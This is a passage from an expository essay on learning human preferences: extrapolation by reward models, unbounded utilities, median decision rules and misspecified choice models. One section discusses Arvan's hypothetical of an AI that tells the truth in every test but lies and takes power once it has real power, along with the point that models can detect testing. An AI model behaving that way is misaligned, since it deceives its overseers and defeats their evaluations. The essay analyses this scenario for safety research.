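If the observer correctly assumes the form of the utility function, the sample can determine predictions at any distance from it. For example, if the observer knew that u had the form Ax/(x + k), the values at 8 and 10 would fix A = 9 and k = 8, which give the utility of every amount. Rocha and colleagues give a larger example with a wave-like function. Once their program had found the exact rule, the training data determined the answers to 56.3% of distant queries. Groups of neural networks were confidently wrong about those queries, and methods that equate distance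 with uncertainty rated those queries the most uncertain. The program's confidence was justified because it had found the right rule, but a program that settled on the wrong exact rule could be just as confident.

### Reward models beyond their comparisons

Distance from the data is harder to define for a language model's reward model, because its inputs are texts, and one text can't be a multiple of another. The layer that outputs the score is usually linear and, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes, acts on the network's final hidden state, a list of numbers that represents the text. Many language models normalise that list first, which limits how large a score a given trained reward model can produce. But this limit can be far above any score in the training data, and scores below it can still be wrong.

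An argument like the Lipschitz one guarantees some predictions close to the comparisons. Suppose A's utility exceeds B's by m. If both options change, A's utility remains higher as long as L times the sum of the two distances is less than m. With L = 1, the utility gap of 5 between 10 units and 0 units guarantees that any amount between 7.5 and 12.5 has higher utility than any amount below 2.5. It guarantees nothing about 30 units, which is too far from 10.

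Tao, Du and Li (2025), in *Limited Preference Data?*, use a similar guarantee to create extra training data. They add a little random noise to compressed representations of answers that people have already compared, and keep the original verdicts. They prove that the preferred answer's lead shrinks by at most an amount proportional to the noise, plus an amount for errors in decoding the representation. If the noise is small and the initial lead is large, the verdict still holds. The theorem doesn't guarantee this for answers far from the original ones.

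*Position* (2026), a paper on reward models for robots, documents failures further outside the sampled region. It tested three leading models on videos of real robots failing. In one video a robot hit a bowl, and in another it spilled nuts outside a plate. All three models kept raising the reward during the failure. The paper attributes this to training data that paired signs of progress with success and lacked explicit examples of bad behaviour. A rule that rewards visible progress fits such data well, much as a straight line fits the three points of the running example.

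Language models can produce similar cases, because training an assistant against a reward model changes the kind of answers it gives. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that the new answers may have styles, lengths or loopholes that were rare in the comparisons, so the reward model has to extrapolate. It defines the reward-model generalisation gap as the difference between how well the reward model predicts preferences on the original answers and how well it does so on the new ones. For example, a reward model that has learned to use length as a sign of quality may predict well on the original answers but badly on the new ones.

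*When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) tests reward models on kinds of preference data absent from their training data. A held-out set from the original source shows whether a model learned that source's preferences, but not whether it remains useful when the prompts or the style of the answers change.

Adding known failures to the training data can help. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (2025) describes a method that searches for a reward model's mistakes and retrains it on them. Using only 5% of the examples made the model more robust to altered inputs, with little loss of usefulness. Generating every failure may be intractable, according to the paper, and it doesn't claim that the result is robust everywhere.

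### Arvan's argument from infinitely many functions

If infinitely many functions fit any finite record, testing may never show which one a machine has learned. The philosopher Marcus Arvan (2025) argues this about language models in *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals* and concludes that reliable alignment is impossible. He is writing about inferring a machine's rule from its behaviour, whereas IRL infers a person's values, but the logical problem is the same.

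His example in Scientific American compares a rule of telling humans the truth with a rule of telling them the truth until gaining power over humanity at midnight on 1 January 2026, and then lying. All behaviour before that moment fits both rules. The date passed without a takeover, but changing the year to 2027 produces another rule that fits all behaviour so far.

The argument is stronger with an untested condition in place of a date. Arvan points out that no language model has ever had real power over humanity, so no test has shown how one would behave with it. Researchers can only simulate that situation, and he adds that models can recognise when they are being tested. For any rule that produces good behaviour in every test, there is another that produces the same behaviour in every test but bad behaviour once the power is real. The reasoning is the same as in the tent proof, and it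 doesn't depend on how many bad rules there are. Researchers can test more conditions, but they can't test one that is too dangerous to create.

Probability theory supports this core claim. Let A be the rule that always behaves well and B the rule that departs from it only in the untested condition. Then

odds of A over B after testing = odds before testing × P(results | A)/P(results | B).

Rules A and B predict the same results, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds between them never change. Any confidence in A over B has to come from something other than these results.

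Rules that switch on a date are different, because we can eventually test them by waiting. Suppose the permanent rule starts with probability 1/2, and rules that switch after 1, 2, 3, … years start with 1/4, 1/8, 1/16, … . After ten years without a switch, the permanent rule has a probability of about 99.9%, although infinitely many switching rules still fit the data. If the switch instead depends on a machine having real power, and no machine has had it, ten more years of good behaviour do not change the odds.

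### Why counting is not enough

The number of rules that fit the data doesn't determine how likely any group of them is, so misaligned functions aren't more probable just because there are more of them, though some people conclude that they are. In the example with dates, infinitely many rivals survive, but their total probability is about 0.1%. Infinitely many rules can't all have the same positive probability, because the total would exceed 1.

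*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* makes this objection to a related argument by Joe Carlsmith, who has written about whether AI systems might scheme against their developers. The essay applies the same reasoning to a network that learns to add four-digit numbers. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible answers to each, so the number of possible functions has about 430 million digits. After training on 992 problems, the number of functions that fit still has about 430 million digits, and almost all of these functions give mostly wrong answers to the remaining problems. If every function that fitted were equally likely, the network would almost certainly fail on new problems, but in practice such networks generalise.

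Experiments cited in the essay show that networks can represent functions that fit the training data but generalise badly. When researchers deliberately rewarded networks for doing badly on other data, they found some that were nearly perfect in training and no better than chance on a separate test set. Networks trained in the ordinary way reached 98.5% on that test set. The training procedure is therefore much more likely to produce some functions than others that fit equally well.

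This answers the counting argument, but the evidence comes mostly from inside the sampled region. The new addition problems had four digits, like the training problems. Xu and colleagues' ReLU networks also generalised well within their training range, but their strong bias towards straight lines produced wrong predictions outside it. A strong bias towards certain functions helps in the untested region only if it matches the true function there.

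### What a simplicity prior can do

A simplicity prior gives shorter descriptions more probability, typically halving it for each extra binary digit, or bit. "Always tell the truth" is shorter than the same rule with an exception, so it gets more probability than any one such rule, but there are many possible exceptions. If it takes c extra bits to indicate that an exception follows, and no exception's description is the beginning of another's, then all the rules with an exception together have at most 2^(−c) times the probability of the plain rule. This limit is about one in a thousand if c is 10, and one half if c is 1.

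The value of c depends on the language of the descriptions. Nelson Goodman illustrated this problem with the word "grue", which describes things that are green if first observed before some future date and blue otherwise. Every emerald observed so far is both green and grue. In English, "grue" needs a longer definition than "green" because it has to mention the date, but the reverse would be true in a language whose basic words were "grue" and its counterpart "bleen". Scorzato (2025), in *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman’s new riddle of induction*, proposes defining the complexity of a model's assumptions together with what counts as a direct measurement. For instance, a colour meter alone can detect green, but detecting grue also requires a clock.

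*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* also warns that "simplicity" is ambiguous, and that what matters is which functions training favours. It suggests that networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change only slightly when their inputs change slightly, which would make it hard to learn a rule that switches from honesty to deception on a subtle cue. This is similar to assuming a small Lipschitz constant, and it has the same limitation. A function that changes slowly can still change a great deal over a large distance, and real control of a power grid may differ from a test in many ways at once.

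Arvan's argument shows that behaviour in tests can't by itself exclude a rule that departs from good behaviour only in untested conditions, but it doesn't show that training is likely to produce such a rule. Few engineered systems could meet his standard of reliability through testing alone. Engineers can't test a processor on every pair of numbers, for example, but they can verify the design of its division circuit mathematically. Arvan denies that studying a language model's internals can provide similar assurance, because that evidence also comes from a small part of the situations the model could face. That objection would not rule out a proof based on the network's structure, though researchers would have to find one.

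His critics have shown that the number of bad functions is no evidence that training will select one, but they have not shown that training favours good behaviour in untested conditions. The essay gives a few brief reasons to expect that it does and leaves the full case to a later post.

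## Utilities without an upper bound

Two of the functions from the first section fit every judgement about amounts from 0 to 10. One stays at 5 for all larger amounts, while the other keeps rising by 0.25 per unit without limit. Judgements about larger amounts would not settle whether the utility function has an upper bound, because whatever the largest amount tested, one function that fits the data levels off just beyond it and another never does.

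The general reason is the extreme value theorem, by which a continuous function on a closed, bounded region of finite-dimensional space has a largest and a smallest value. Any finite set of tested outcomes fits inside such a region, so a continuous utility function is bounded on it even if it is unbounded elsewhere. No finite sample can therefore show whether a person's utility has an upper limit. Assuming that utility is Lipschitz, that more is never worse and that returns diminish doesn't help, because both functions have all three properties.

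A sample can only show that the range of utility has at least a certain size. In the discussion under *Median utility rather than mean?*, a 2015 LessWrong post by Stuart Armstrong, a commenter proposed a test that illustrates this. Start with two outcomes, such as 10 units and nothing, and a tiny probability p. Then look for a terrible outcome C and a wonderful outcome D for which the person prefers

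nothing, with a chance p of D instead, to 10 units, with a chance p of C instead.

Utility is unbounded if, for every probability p above zero, there is a pair of outcomes C and D such that the person would accept a 1 − p chance of losing 5 units of utility in return for a p chance of getting D instead of C. The person has this preference when p(u(D) − u(C)) is more than (1 − p) × 5. If no such pair exists for some p, utility is bounded. Finding a pair for p = 0.001 shows that the range of utility is more than 4,995, but not that it is unbounded, because a smaller p would always require a wider range. Failing to find a pair does not show that utility is bounded unless the observer has tried every possible outcome.

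In "Pascal's mugging", a stranger asks for a small payment and promises an astronomically large reward in return. Most people refuse, but they may do so because they think the promise is so unlikely to be kept that even a reward that large doesn't justify the payment. Their refusal therefore doesn't prove that their utility is bounded, although the commenter thought it did.

### Large gaps are hard to measure

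Comparisons reveal little about a very large difference in utility, even when the observer can test the two outcomes directly. The Bradley–Terry model itself allows differences of any size. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains that the model's original form gives each option a positive strength, and that utility is the logarithm of that strength.

For a gap g, the better option wins with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−g)). A small change in g changes p by p(1 − p) times as much. The standard error of the observed win rate after n comparisons is √(p(1 − p)/n), and dividing it by p(1 − p) gives the standard error of the gap:

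1/√(n p(1 − p)).

Each comparison therefore supplies an amount of information equal to p(1 − p), and a standard error of 0.5 takes 4/(p(1 − p)) comparisons.

| Gap in utility | Better option wins | Information per comparison | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.1% | 0.197 | About 20 |
| 5 | 99.33% | 0.0066 | About 600 |
| 10 | 99.9955% | 0.000045 | About 88,000 |

For large gaps, each extra unit multiplies the number of comparisons needed by about 2.7. The size of the gap can only be estimated from how often the worse option wins, and at a gap of 10 that happens about once in 22,000 comparisons. A thousand comparisons would probably be unanimous, which would suggest that the gap is at least 5.8 but put no upper limit on it. Careless mistakes also hide large gaps. If annotators press the wrong button 1% of the time, whatever the options, the better option can't win more than 99%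 of the time, and the estimate stays near 4.6 however large the true gap is.

Intermediate options make the task much easier. If nine options divide a gap of 10 into ten steps of 1, the variances of the ten estimates add, so each step needs about 200 comparisons, or about 2,000 in all. Four steps of 2.5 need only about 900 in all. With steps of that size, the total grows with the square of the gap, so a gap of 1,000 would take about 9 million comparisons. Adding the steps together also adds up any systematic error in the choice model. A bias of 0.05 in each of the ten steps becomes a bias of 0.5 in the total, which more data would not reduce.

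The same loss of information affects theoretical guarantees for language models. In *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) study online RLHF, in which developers collect new comparisons as the assistant's answers change. They report that all earlier bounds on the number of samples grow exponentially with R_max, the largest possible difference in reward, and attribute this to converting win rates to rewards, which divides the error by p(1 − p), where p is the win rate.

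Their solution resembles chaining. The algorithm trains an assistant against a fixed opponent, makes the improved assistant the next opponent, and repeats this for about R_max rounds. If preference probabilities are linear in known features, the resulting bound grows as the seventh power of R_max. Doubling R_max then multiplies the bound by 128, which is still a lot, but far less than exponential growth would give when R_max is large.

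Chen and colleagues used an 8-billion-parameter model to compare two ways of collecting data for a standard algorithm. One drew both answers from the latest version of the assistant, and the other drew one of them from the original version. After two rounds, the resulting assistants beat the original version 87.0% and 86.8% of the time, but their average rewards were −3.35 and −4.09. The win rates were almost equal because the original version was a weak opponent. A reward model judged all the answers, so the experiment doesn't show how people would have judged them.

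*Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (Viano, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives an upper bound on the number of comparisons needed to train an assistant without fitting a separate reward model. The bound is proportional to R_max² e^(4R_max). Raising R_max from 5 to 10 multiplies it by about 2 billion, whereas the table's requirement for a single gap rises by a factor of about 150. The bound covers a harder problem, and it may also be far higher than the number of comparisons actually needed.

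Viano and colleagues prove that the exponential factor disappears if the data include accurate ratings of how much better one answer is than the other. Their guarantees allow for some error in the ratings. But the ratings have to match the annotator's underlying utility, and in a popular dataset the paper discusses, a language model produced them.

### Gambles that depend on the tail

The low probability of an extreme outcome does not always make up for a large error about its utility. In the running example, suppose the assistant can choose between 10 units for certain, worth 5, and a gamble with a 1-in-10,000 chance of 1,000,010 units and otherwise nothing. If we assume L = 1 and that more is never worse, the envelope from the previous section puts the utility of the prize between 5 and 1,000,005, so the gamble is worth between 0.0005 and about 100. Assuming diminishing returns as well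 lowers the upper limit to about 25, which is still above 5.

| Utility beyond 10 units | Utility of the prize | Expected utility of the gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Flat at 5 | 5 | 0.0005 |
| 9x/(x + 8) | 9.0 | 0.0009 |
| 2.07 ln(1 + x) | 28.6 | 0.003 |
| Rising by 0.25 per unit | 250,005 | 25 |
| Rising by 1 per unit | 1,000,005 | 100 |

The gamble is the better choice if the prize has a utility above 50,000. For that, utility must rise by an average of about 0.05 per unit over a million untested units. In the sample, it rises by 0.25 per unit between 8 and 10, so the choice depends on how quickly this rate falls above 10. Further judgements about small amounts could not raise the lower limit on the prize's utility, because u might become flat immediately after 10.

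The logarithm in the table has no upper limit, yet it gives the gamble almost no value. With an unbounded utility function, though, a large enough prize makes a gamble attractive at any probability above zero. For the logarithm and a 1-in-10,000 chance, the number of units in that prize would have about 10,500 digits.

The observer could ask the person about the gamble. One answer would show whether they value the prize at more than 50,000, provided they understand the choice. Jeffrey Russell and Yoaav Isaacs distrust such answers in *Infinite Prospects* (2020). They cite a classic experiment in which one group was willing to pay no more to save 20,000 birds than another group to save 2,000. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion raised a similar worry about learning utility functions, since people may be unable to understand the extreme outcomes they would have to judge.

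### Gambles with infinitely many outcomes

In the St Petersburg game, someone flips a fair coin until it comes up heads. The prize is $2 if this happens on the first flip, $4 on the second, $8 on the third, and so on. Russell and Isaacs imagine a player called Lin who values every dollar equally. If the game stopped paying after n flips, it would be worth

½ × 2 + ¼ × 4 + … + (1/2ⁿ) × 2ⁿ = n dollars.

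The full game is better than every shortened version, so it is worth more to Lin than any finite sum. But it always pays a finite sum, so she wouldn't trade anything worth more than all finite sums for it, and no price exactly matches its value to her.

Diminishing returns give the original St Petersburg game a finite value. Under the utility function 2.07 ln(1 + x), the game, which pays 2, 4, 8, … units, has an expected utility of about 3.4, the same as 4.3 units for certain. But the logarithm is unbounded, so someone could offer prizes large enough to have utilities of 2, 4, 8, …, which would make the expected utility infinite. A game like this can be constructed for any utility function without an upper bound.

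These games conflict with a natural extension of von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom. Under Countable Independence, replacing every part of a gamble with something at least as good never makes the gamble worse, and it makes the gamble strictly better if at least one part strictly improves. This applies even to gambles with infinitely many parts. If utility has no upper limit, a contradiction follows:

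1. Choose outcomes x₁, x₂, x₃, … with utilities of at least 2, 4, 8, … .
2. Let the gamble X give xₙ with probability 1/2ⁿ. A shortened version of X that pays nothing after n outcomes is worth at least n, so X is better than every one of its own outcomes.
3. Replace each outcome in X with a ticket for X itself. Every part has improved, so the new gamble must be strictly better than X.
4. The new gamble always leads to a ticket for X, so it is X. X would have to be strictly better than itself.

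The same reasoning rules out utilities without a lower bound. The ordinary axiom covers only finitely many parts, so it does not lead to this contradiction.

Russell and Isaacs defend the extension with a story in which Lin holds a ticket for one St Petersburg game. A stranger offers her a ticket for a second game, played with a different coin, plus $100, in exchange for hers. The trip to make the swap costs $50, so it seems worthwhile. When she arrives, she learns that the stranger's ticket has won $16. Her own ticket is worth more than $116 to her, so she keeps it and goes home $50 poorer. She would have done the same whatever the stranger's ticket had won, and could have foreseen this before she left. Russell and Isaacs point out that people defend the ordinary axiom with the same kind of argument, because someone who breaks it can also end up following a plan that is certain to turn out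 worse than another available to them.

One way to avoid the conclusion is to drop the assumption that a person must be able to rank every such gamble. *Unbounded Expected Utility* (Fishburn, 1975) gives axioms for a restricted set of gambles, all with finite expected utility, that allow infinitely many outcomes without requiring u to be bounded. *Utility need not be bounded*, a LessWrong post, makes a similar change to Leonard Savage's axioms, which derive both probabilities and utilities from preferences. It traces the usual conclusion that utility is bounded to the way those axioms handle infinite games, and offers a version that permits unbounded utility. Whether utility has to be bounded therefore depends partly on which hypothetical gambles the axioms include, and no finite record of choices can settle that.

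Countable Independence also doesn't require bounded utility if the observer allows utilities that aren't real numbers. Russell and Isaacs describe a person who considers a trip to the aquarium infinitely better than a trip to the park. She prefers whichever option gives a higher chance of the aquarium, however small the difference, and considers the park only to break ties. Her preferences satisfy Countable Independence, but no real-valued utility function represents them. IRL and preference learning fit real numbers to choices, so they couldn't represent her preferences.

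### Agents that consider every computable world

Nobody has enough money to offer the St Petersburg game, but an agent with an unbounded utility function can face a similar problem without being offered it. *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (de Blanc, 2007) shows this for an agent that gives positive probability to every computable environment that fits its observations, where a positive computable function sets a minimum for each probability. If the agent's utility function is computable, its expected utilities converge if and only if that function is bounded.

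The proof relies on short programs that output enormous numbers. Let B(j) be the largest output among the first j programs that stop. B exceeds any given computable function infinitely often. For each program that stops, there is a possible environment that matches all the data so far and then yields at least as much utility as the number the program outputs. These environments may be very improbable, but the lower bound on their probabilities falls only at a computable rate. Infinitely many of them therefore have a utility larger than 1 divided by their probability. Each of these adds at least 1 to the expected utility sum or subtracts at least 1 from it, so the sum cannot converge.

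This happens even if the agent knows its utility function exactly, and no finite number of observations prevents it. In *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (2009), de Blanc extends the argument to agents that act repeatedly. If utility depends on what the agent perceives and is unbounded above in a way that a program can verify, the expected utility of every policy is either infinite or undefined. If utility is also unbounded below in the same way, the expected utility of every policy is undefined. In either case, the agent can't use expected utility to compare policies.

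De Blanc suggests several ways to avoid the theorem's conclusion. The agent could consider fewer environments, or care about something other than its own perceptions, in which case the theorem no longer applies. An uncomputable utility function can be unbounded and still have finite expectations. He thinks a bounded utility function may be the simplest solution.

Finite expected utilities don't guarantee a best policy, though. Suppose an agent can collect a prize on any day, and collecting on day n has utility 1 − 1/n, while never collecting has utility 0. This function is bounded, but no day is best because collecting a day later always has higher utility. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) extends AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment, to utility functions other than a sum of rewards. It requires utility to be continuous over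 whole histories so that an optimal policy exists. The prize example fails this condition because, as the wait grows, the history approaches the one in which the agent never collects, but the utility approaches 1 instead of 0.

If each step has only finitely many possible actions and observations, the set of all histories is compact, a generalisation of being closed and bounded. The extreme value theorem then implies that any continuous utility function on this set is bounded. This argument doesn't apply to the running example, because the amount of the good has no upper limit.

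### What a cap costs

A cap on utility keeps expected utilities finite and limits the harm from errors about rare outcomes. If utility always lies between 0 and 9, a 1-in-10,000 chance of any outcome can change expected utility by at most 0.0009.

The disadvantage of a bounded utility function is that it assigns nearly the same value to all very large outcomes. Under 9x/(x + 8), 1,000 units are worth 8.93 and a million are worth 8.9999. Someone with 1,000 units would refuse to risk them for a million if the chance of ending up with nothing were more than about 0.8%. Someone with a million would refuse a 1 in 100,000 chance of losing everything, however large the prize.

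Beckstead and Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, call this kind of theory timid, because it allows someone to pass up an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a tiny increase in risk. They show that the alternatives are also unattractive. Under a reckless theory, one should give up any certain good for an arbitrarily small chance of a large enough gain. A theory that is neither timid nor reckless must violate transitivity, one of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms.

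*Some thoughts on fanaticism* describes a series of trades that shows why all three are hard to avoid. Someone starts with a guaranteed reward and can repeatedly exchange it for a vastly larger one with a slightly lower probability. Each trade seems like an improvement, but if each one reduces the probability by 1% of its current value, a thousand trades leave about a 1 in 23,000 chance of getting anything. A person with bounded utility must refuse at some point, even if the next reward is a billion times larger. The post tries to avoid the problem by ignoring probabilities, and changes in probability, that fall below a threshold.

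The level of the cap is also arbitrary. Suppose u rises by 0.25 per unit beyond 10 until it reaches a cap. With a cap of 40,000, the 1-in-10,000 gamble above is worth 4, so the assistant should take the certain 10 units. With a cap of 60,000, it is worth 6, so the assistant should gamble. Both functions fit every judgement in the sample. A designer might reasonably choose a low cap as a precaution, but would need evidence beyond the sample to claim that the person's own utility stops rising there.

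Russell and Isaacs are unconvinced by the usual arguments that rational people must have bounded utility. They find it unclear whether real people have bounded utility, and they point out that the mathematical convenience of bounded utility doesn't make unbounded preferences irrational.

### Maximising the median instead

Armstrong's post proposes changing the decision rule instead of the utility function. His agent picks the policy with the highest median outcome, where half the possible results are at least as good as the median and half are at least as bad. This rule requires only a ranking of outcomes. In the running example, the median result of the 1-in-10,000 gamble is nothing, so the agent takes the 10 units whatever the prize is worth. The St Petersburg game isn't a problem either, because half the time it pays just $2.

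The same insensitivity leads to bad decisions about ordinary risks. If the lifetime chance of a fatal car accident is below 50%, the median outcome is survival with or without a seatbelt, so the agent never makes the small effort of buckling up. Armstrong calls this ridiculous, but argues that it comes from looking at one kind of decision in isolation. When an agent chooses a single policy for its whole life, many small risks and benefits add up, and the median tends to move towards the mean.

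Armstrong illustrates this with repeated bets. Suppose a bet costs £0.10 and has a 20% chance of paying £1. The median result of one bet is a loss of £0.10, so the agent refuses it. Over 100 independent bets, the median number of wins is 20, so the median profit is £10, the same as the mean. The agent therefore accepts nearly all of them.

A commenter objected that this works only when the effects of separate decisions add up. House insurance is worth nothing to a median maximiser, because losing a house puts the person in the worse half of outcomes with or without a payout. Armstrong replied that other decisions, including imagined ones, would bring the median closer to the mean. The median is always within one standard deviation of the mean, but this gives the reply only limited support, because the standard deviation can be infinite when utility is unbounded.

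As a compromise, another commenter suggested averaging random batches of n outcomes and taking the median of those averages. With n = 100, the rule roughly ignores events with less than a 1% chance. For the 1-in-10,000 gamble, most batches contain no prize until n reaches about 6,900, so the rule gives the gamble no value below that number. The size of the prize matters again once n is larger. The designer therefore has to choose n instead of a cap on utility.

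Armstrong then argued that people's desires don't satisfy the independence axiom, so any process that turns them into a utility function has to add the missing consistency. He expected IRL to produce somewhat different functions if programmers trained it on different problems or had different intuitions about which choices were mistakes. The commenter who had raised the insurance example agreed that the result depends on how the observer samples the cases, but considered this a defect of IRL unless someone could show that one way of sampling best reveals people's underlying preferences.

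Sampling can matter even when the person is perfectly consistent. Suppose their true utility is 9x/(x + 8), but two observers each fit a multiple of ln(1 + x). One tests 0, 8 and 10 units and gets 2.07 ln(1 + x). The other tests 100 and 1,000 units and gets 1.45 ln(1 + x). Neither makes a measurement error, yet they predict utilities of 28.6 and 20.0 for 1,000,010 units, while the true value is 9.0.

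## When the assumed model of human choice is wrong

Most of the guarantees so far assume that the observer knows the rule that turns a person's utility into choices. If the observer assumes the wrong rule, more data reduce the sampling error in the estimate but not the error caused by the wrong rule.

Suppose the person with two buttons values each step in state 1 at 1 and each step in state 0 at 0. Their discount factor is 0.5, so they press the right button 62% of the time. An observer who assumes a discount factor of 0.9 would infer from that rate that a step in state 1 is worth only 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56. After 100 presses, the observer's 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.1 to 1.0, so it barely includes the true value of 1. After 10,000 presses, it runs from 0.51 to 0.60 and excludes the true value. An assistant using this estimate would refuse to trade something the person values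 at 0.7 for an extra step in state 1, and the person would miss a gain of 0.3.

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe where such an observer ends up. With unlimited data, the estimate converges to a reward function Rₕ that satisfies

f(Rₕ) = g(R*),

where R* is the true reward function, g is the rule the person really follows, and f is the rule the observer assumes. The size of the sample doesn't appear in this equation. If f and g differ, Rₕ can stay far from R* however long the observer watches.

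### Separating what people want from how they choose

An observer can't determine both the choice model and the reward from behaviour alone, as Mindermann and Armstrong prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018). They call the choice model a planner, a rule p that takes a reward function R and returns a policy. Even if the observer knows the environment and the person's whole policy π, every pair (p, R) with p(R) = π explains π equally well. Such a pair exists for every reward function, because a planner can ignore the reward and always return π.

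Three of these pairs explain why the person presses red in state 0 and green in state 1:

| Person | Reward for the presses they make | Reward for other presses | How they choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 1 | 0 | Takes the action with the highest reward |
| Anti-rational | −1 | 0 | Takes the action with the lowest reward |
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | Presses red in state 0 and green in state 1, whatever the rewards |

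A helpful machine would encourage these presses if the person were rational and prevent them if the person were anti-rational. If the person were indifferent, it would not matter what the machine did. Data from several environments can resolve the ambiguity that remains when the choice model is correct, but may not resolve this ambiguity about the person's rationality, because a planner can be defined to match whatever the person does in each new environment.

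Mindermann and Armstrong apply a 2017 theorem by Everitt and colleagues, which implies that if every reward function remains possible, any policy the machine follows risks at least half of the largest possible regret. With rewards between −1 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, the largest possible regret is 20, the difference between earning 1 and earning −1 at every step, so every policy risks a regret of at least 10.

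A Bayesian observer can't avoid the problem either, because the likelihood of the behaviour under a given reward depends on how probable each planner is. A natural choice is a simplicity prior, applied to the shortest program that produces each pair. Mindermann and Armstrong show why this doesn't single out the true pair:

1. Applying a planner to its reward function gives the policy, and this takes only a short instruction. No pair that explains the policy can therefore be much simpler than the policy itself.
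2. Another short instruction turns the policy into any of the three pairs in the table, so all three are among the simplest explanations.
3. Take the true pair, reverse the sign of the reward, and let the planner reverse it back before planning. The new pair predicts the same behaviour and is about as simple, but the person it describes wants the opposite.

These steps assume a programming language that can express such operations briefly. As with "grue", someone could invent a language in which the true pair has the shortest description.

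Mindermann and Armstrong also argue, but don't prove, that the true pair is more complex than the three in the table, because it has to specify the strength of every human bias. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Judgements about what is rational also vary between cultures and even within one person, so a pair that matched them would have to encode whose judgements they were. If the true pair takes 100 more bits to describe than the rational one, the prior makes it 2¹⁰⁰ times less probable. Observing more behaviour can't change those odds, because both pairs predict the same actions.

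### What normative assumptions must supply

People nevertheless judge each other's motives and mistakes every day, and they often agree. Since the theorem applies to people as well as machines, Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that people must share assumptions they didn't learn from observation. They call these normative assumptions, and hope that a minimal set, with enough data, will let a machine infer the rest.

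The observer can exclude the anti-rational person by assuming that people get what they want more often than they would by acting at random. This assumption doesn't exclude the rational person in the table, who makes no mistakes because they value each press for its own sake. To exclude that explanation, the observer needs an assumption about which rewards are plausible, such as that people rarely care which button they press.

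The observer must also tell mistakes from unusual preferences. In the running example, the person could be indifferent between 8 units and a stated 90% chance of 10 because of their utility function or because they misjudge the odds. The observer could offer bets to find out how likely the person thinks a stated 90% event is, but would have to assume that the person's bets reflect beliefs and not a taste for gambling.

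Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) report in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that Rohin Shah and colleagues proposed learning people's biases from demonstrations on several similar tasks, but concluded that this was difficult without prior knowledge.

### When a small error in the model stays small

Mindermann and Armstrong allow the planner to be anything, while Hong, Bhatia and Dragan ask what happens if the observer's model is slightly wrong. They measure the model's error by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the logarithm of the ratio of each action's real probability to its probability under the model, averaged over what the person really does. A perfect model has a divergence of zero, and the wrong discount factor in the button example gives a divergence of 0.018.

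In tasks with continuous actions, a small error in the assumed model of human choice can, in the worst case, cause a large error in the inferred reward. For any assumed model, any dataset and any ε above zero, there is a possible person whose behaviour diverges from the model by less than ε in every state and under every reward. Yet the squared error in the reward parameters inferred for that person is more than half of the largest the parameter range allows.

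In their example, someone picks a number between 0 and 1. The parameter θ describes the person's taste, and values near 0 favour low numbers while values near 1 favour high ones. This person's θ is almost 0, but people with such a low θ also greatly overvalue a tiny interval around one number. If that number is 1 and the only recorded choice is 1, the observer infers that θ is about 1. Narrowing the interval brings the person's behaviour as close to the observer's model as desired, but doesn't correct the inference.

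Hong and colleagues consider this case unlikely in practice, because the person would have to depart from the model exactly where the data happen to fall. A rough calculation supports this view. If the divergence is at most 0.001, the person picks numbers in the overvalued intervals at most about 2 percentage points more often than the model predicts. If the model also gives those intervals almost no probability, the chance that ten independent choices all fall in them is less than 1 in 10¹⁶.

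They also prove a reassuring result under two conditions. A single set of reward parameters must fit the data best, and behaviour must be strongly log-concave. This means that the logarithm of each action's probability, as a function of the reward parameters, curves downwards at a rate of at least some c > 0. The expected squared error is then at most

2κ/c,

where κ is the model's average divergence at the true reward, over the states the person visits.

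With unlimited data, fitting finds the parameters with the lowest divergence from the person's behaviour. Because of the curvature, parameters at a distance e from the best fit have a divergence at least ce²/2 higher. The true parameters have a divergence of κ, so if they are at a distance e from the best fit, ce²/2 can be at most κ.

In the button example, suppose the observer fixes the reward in state 0 at zero and considers only rewards between 0 and 1 for state 1. Then c is about 0.17, and the bound allows an error of 0.47, compared with an actual error of 0.44. If the observer considers rewards up to 10, c drops to about 0.0001 and the bound allows an error of 19, which is larger than the whole range. If the reward has no upper limit, no positive c works and the theorem gives no bound. As in the previous section, this happens because choices barely change as a utility gap grows once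 the gap is already large.

Strong log-concavity can fail for other reasons. Hong and colleagues describe a small grid in which going up is the best move when the unknown reward is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not when it is between 4 and 6. The bound also leaves out sampling error, because Hong and colleagues define the true reward as the one the correct model would infer from the same data.

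For particular biases, the divergence itself can be bounded. If a person's discount factor is wrong, the bound is proportional to the size of the error, but it can be very loose. With two actions, rewards of at most 1, and discount factors of 0.5 and 0.9, the bound is 32, while the actual divergence is 0.018.

In their simulations, the error in the inferred reward fell as the simulated person's bias decreased. In each of three grid worlds, the person could head for a distant goal worth 3 or stop at a waypoint worth 1, and each move had a 30% chance of going in an unintended direction. The person either underestimated that chance or discounted the future too heavily, while the observer assumed the person's behaviour was noisily optimal.

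They also collected data from ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a craft onto a landing pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. The researchers trained a policy to imitate the players, then inferred the pad's position from its behaviour. The error in their estimate fell as they shifted the assumed model from near-optimal play towards the imitation.

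This is an easy test, because there was only one number to infer and the researchers already had the policy the model was supposed to match. An observer who doesn't know the true reward can't measure the model's divergence at that reward, so they can't be sure a revised model is better. Hong and colleagues warn that relying on the bound when its conditions fail could lead to catastrophically bad inferences that no one notices.

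### Which wrong models are harmless

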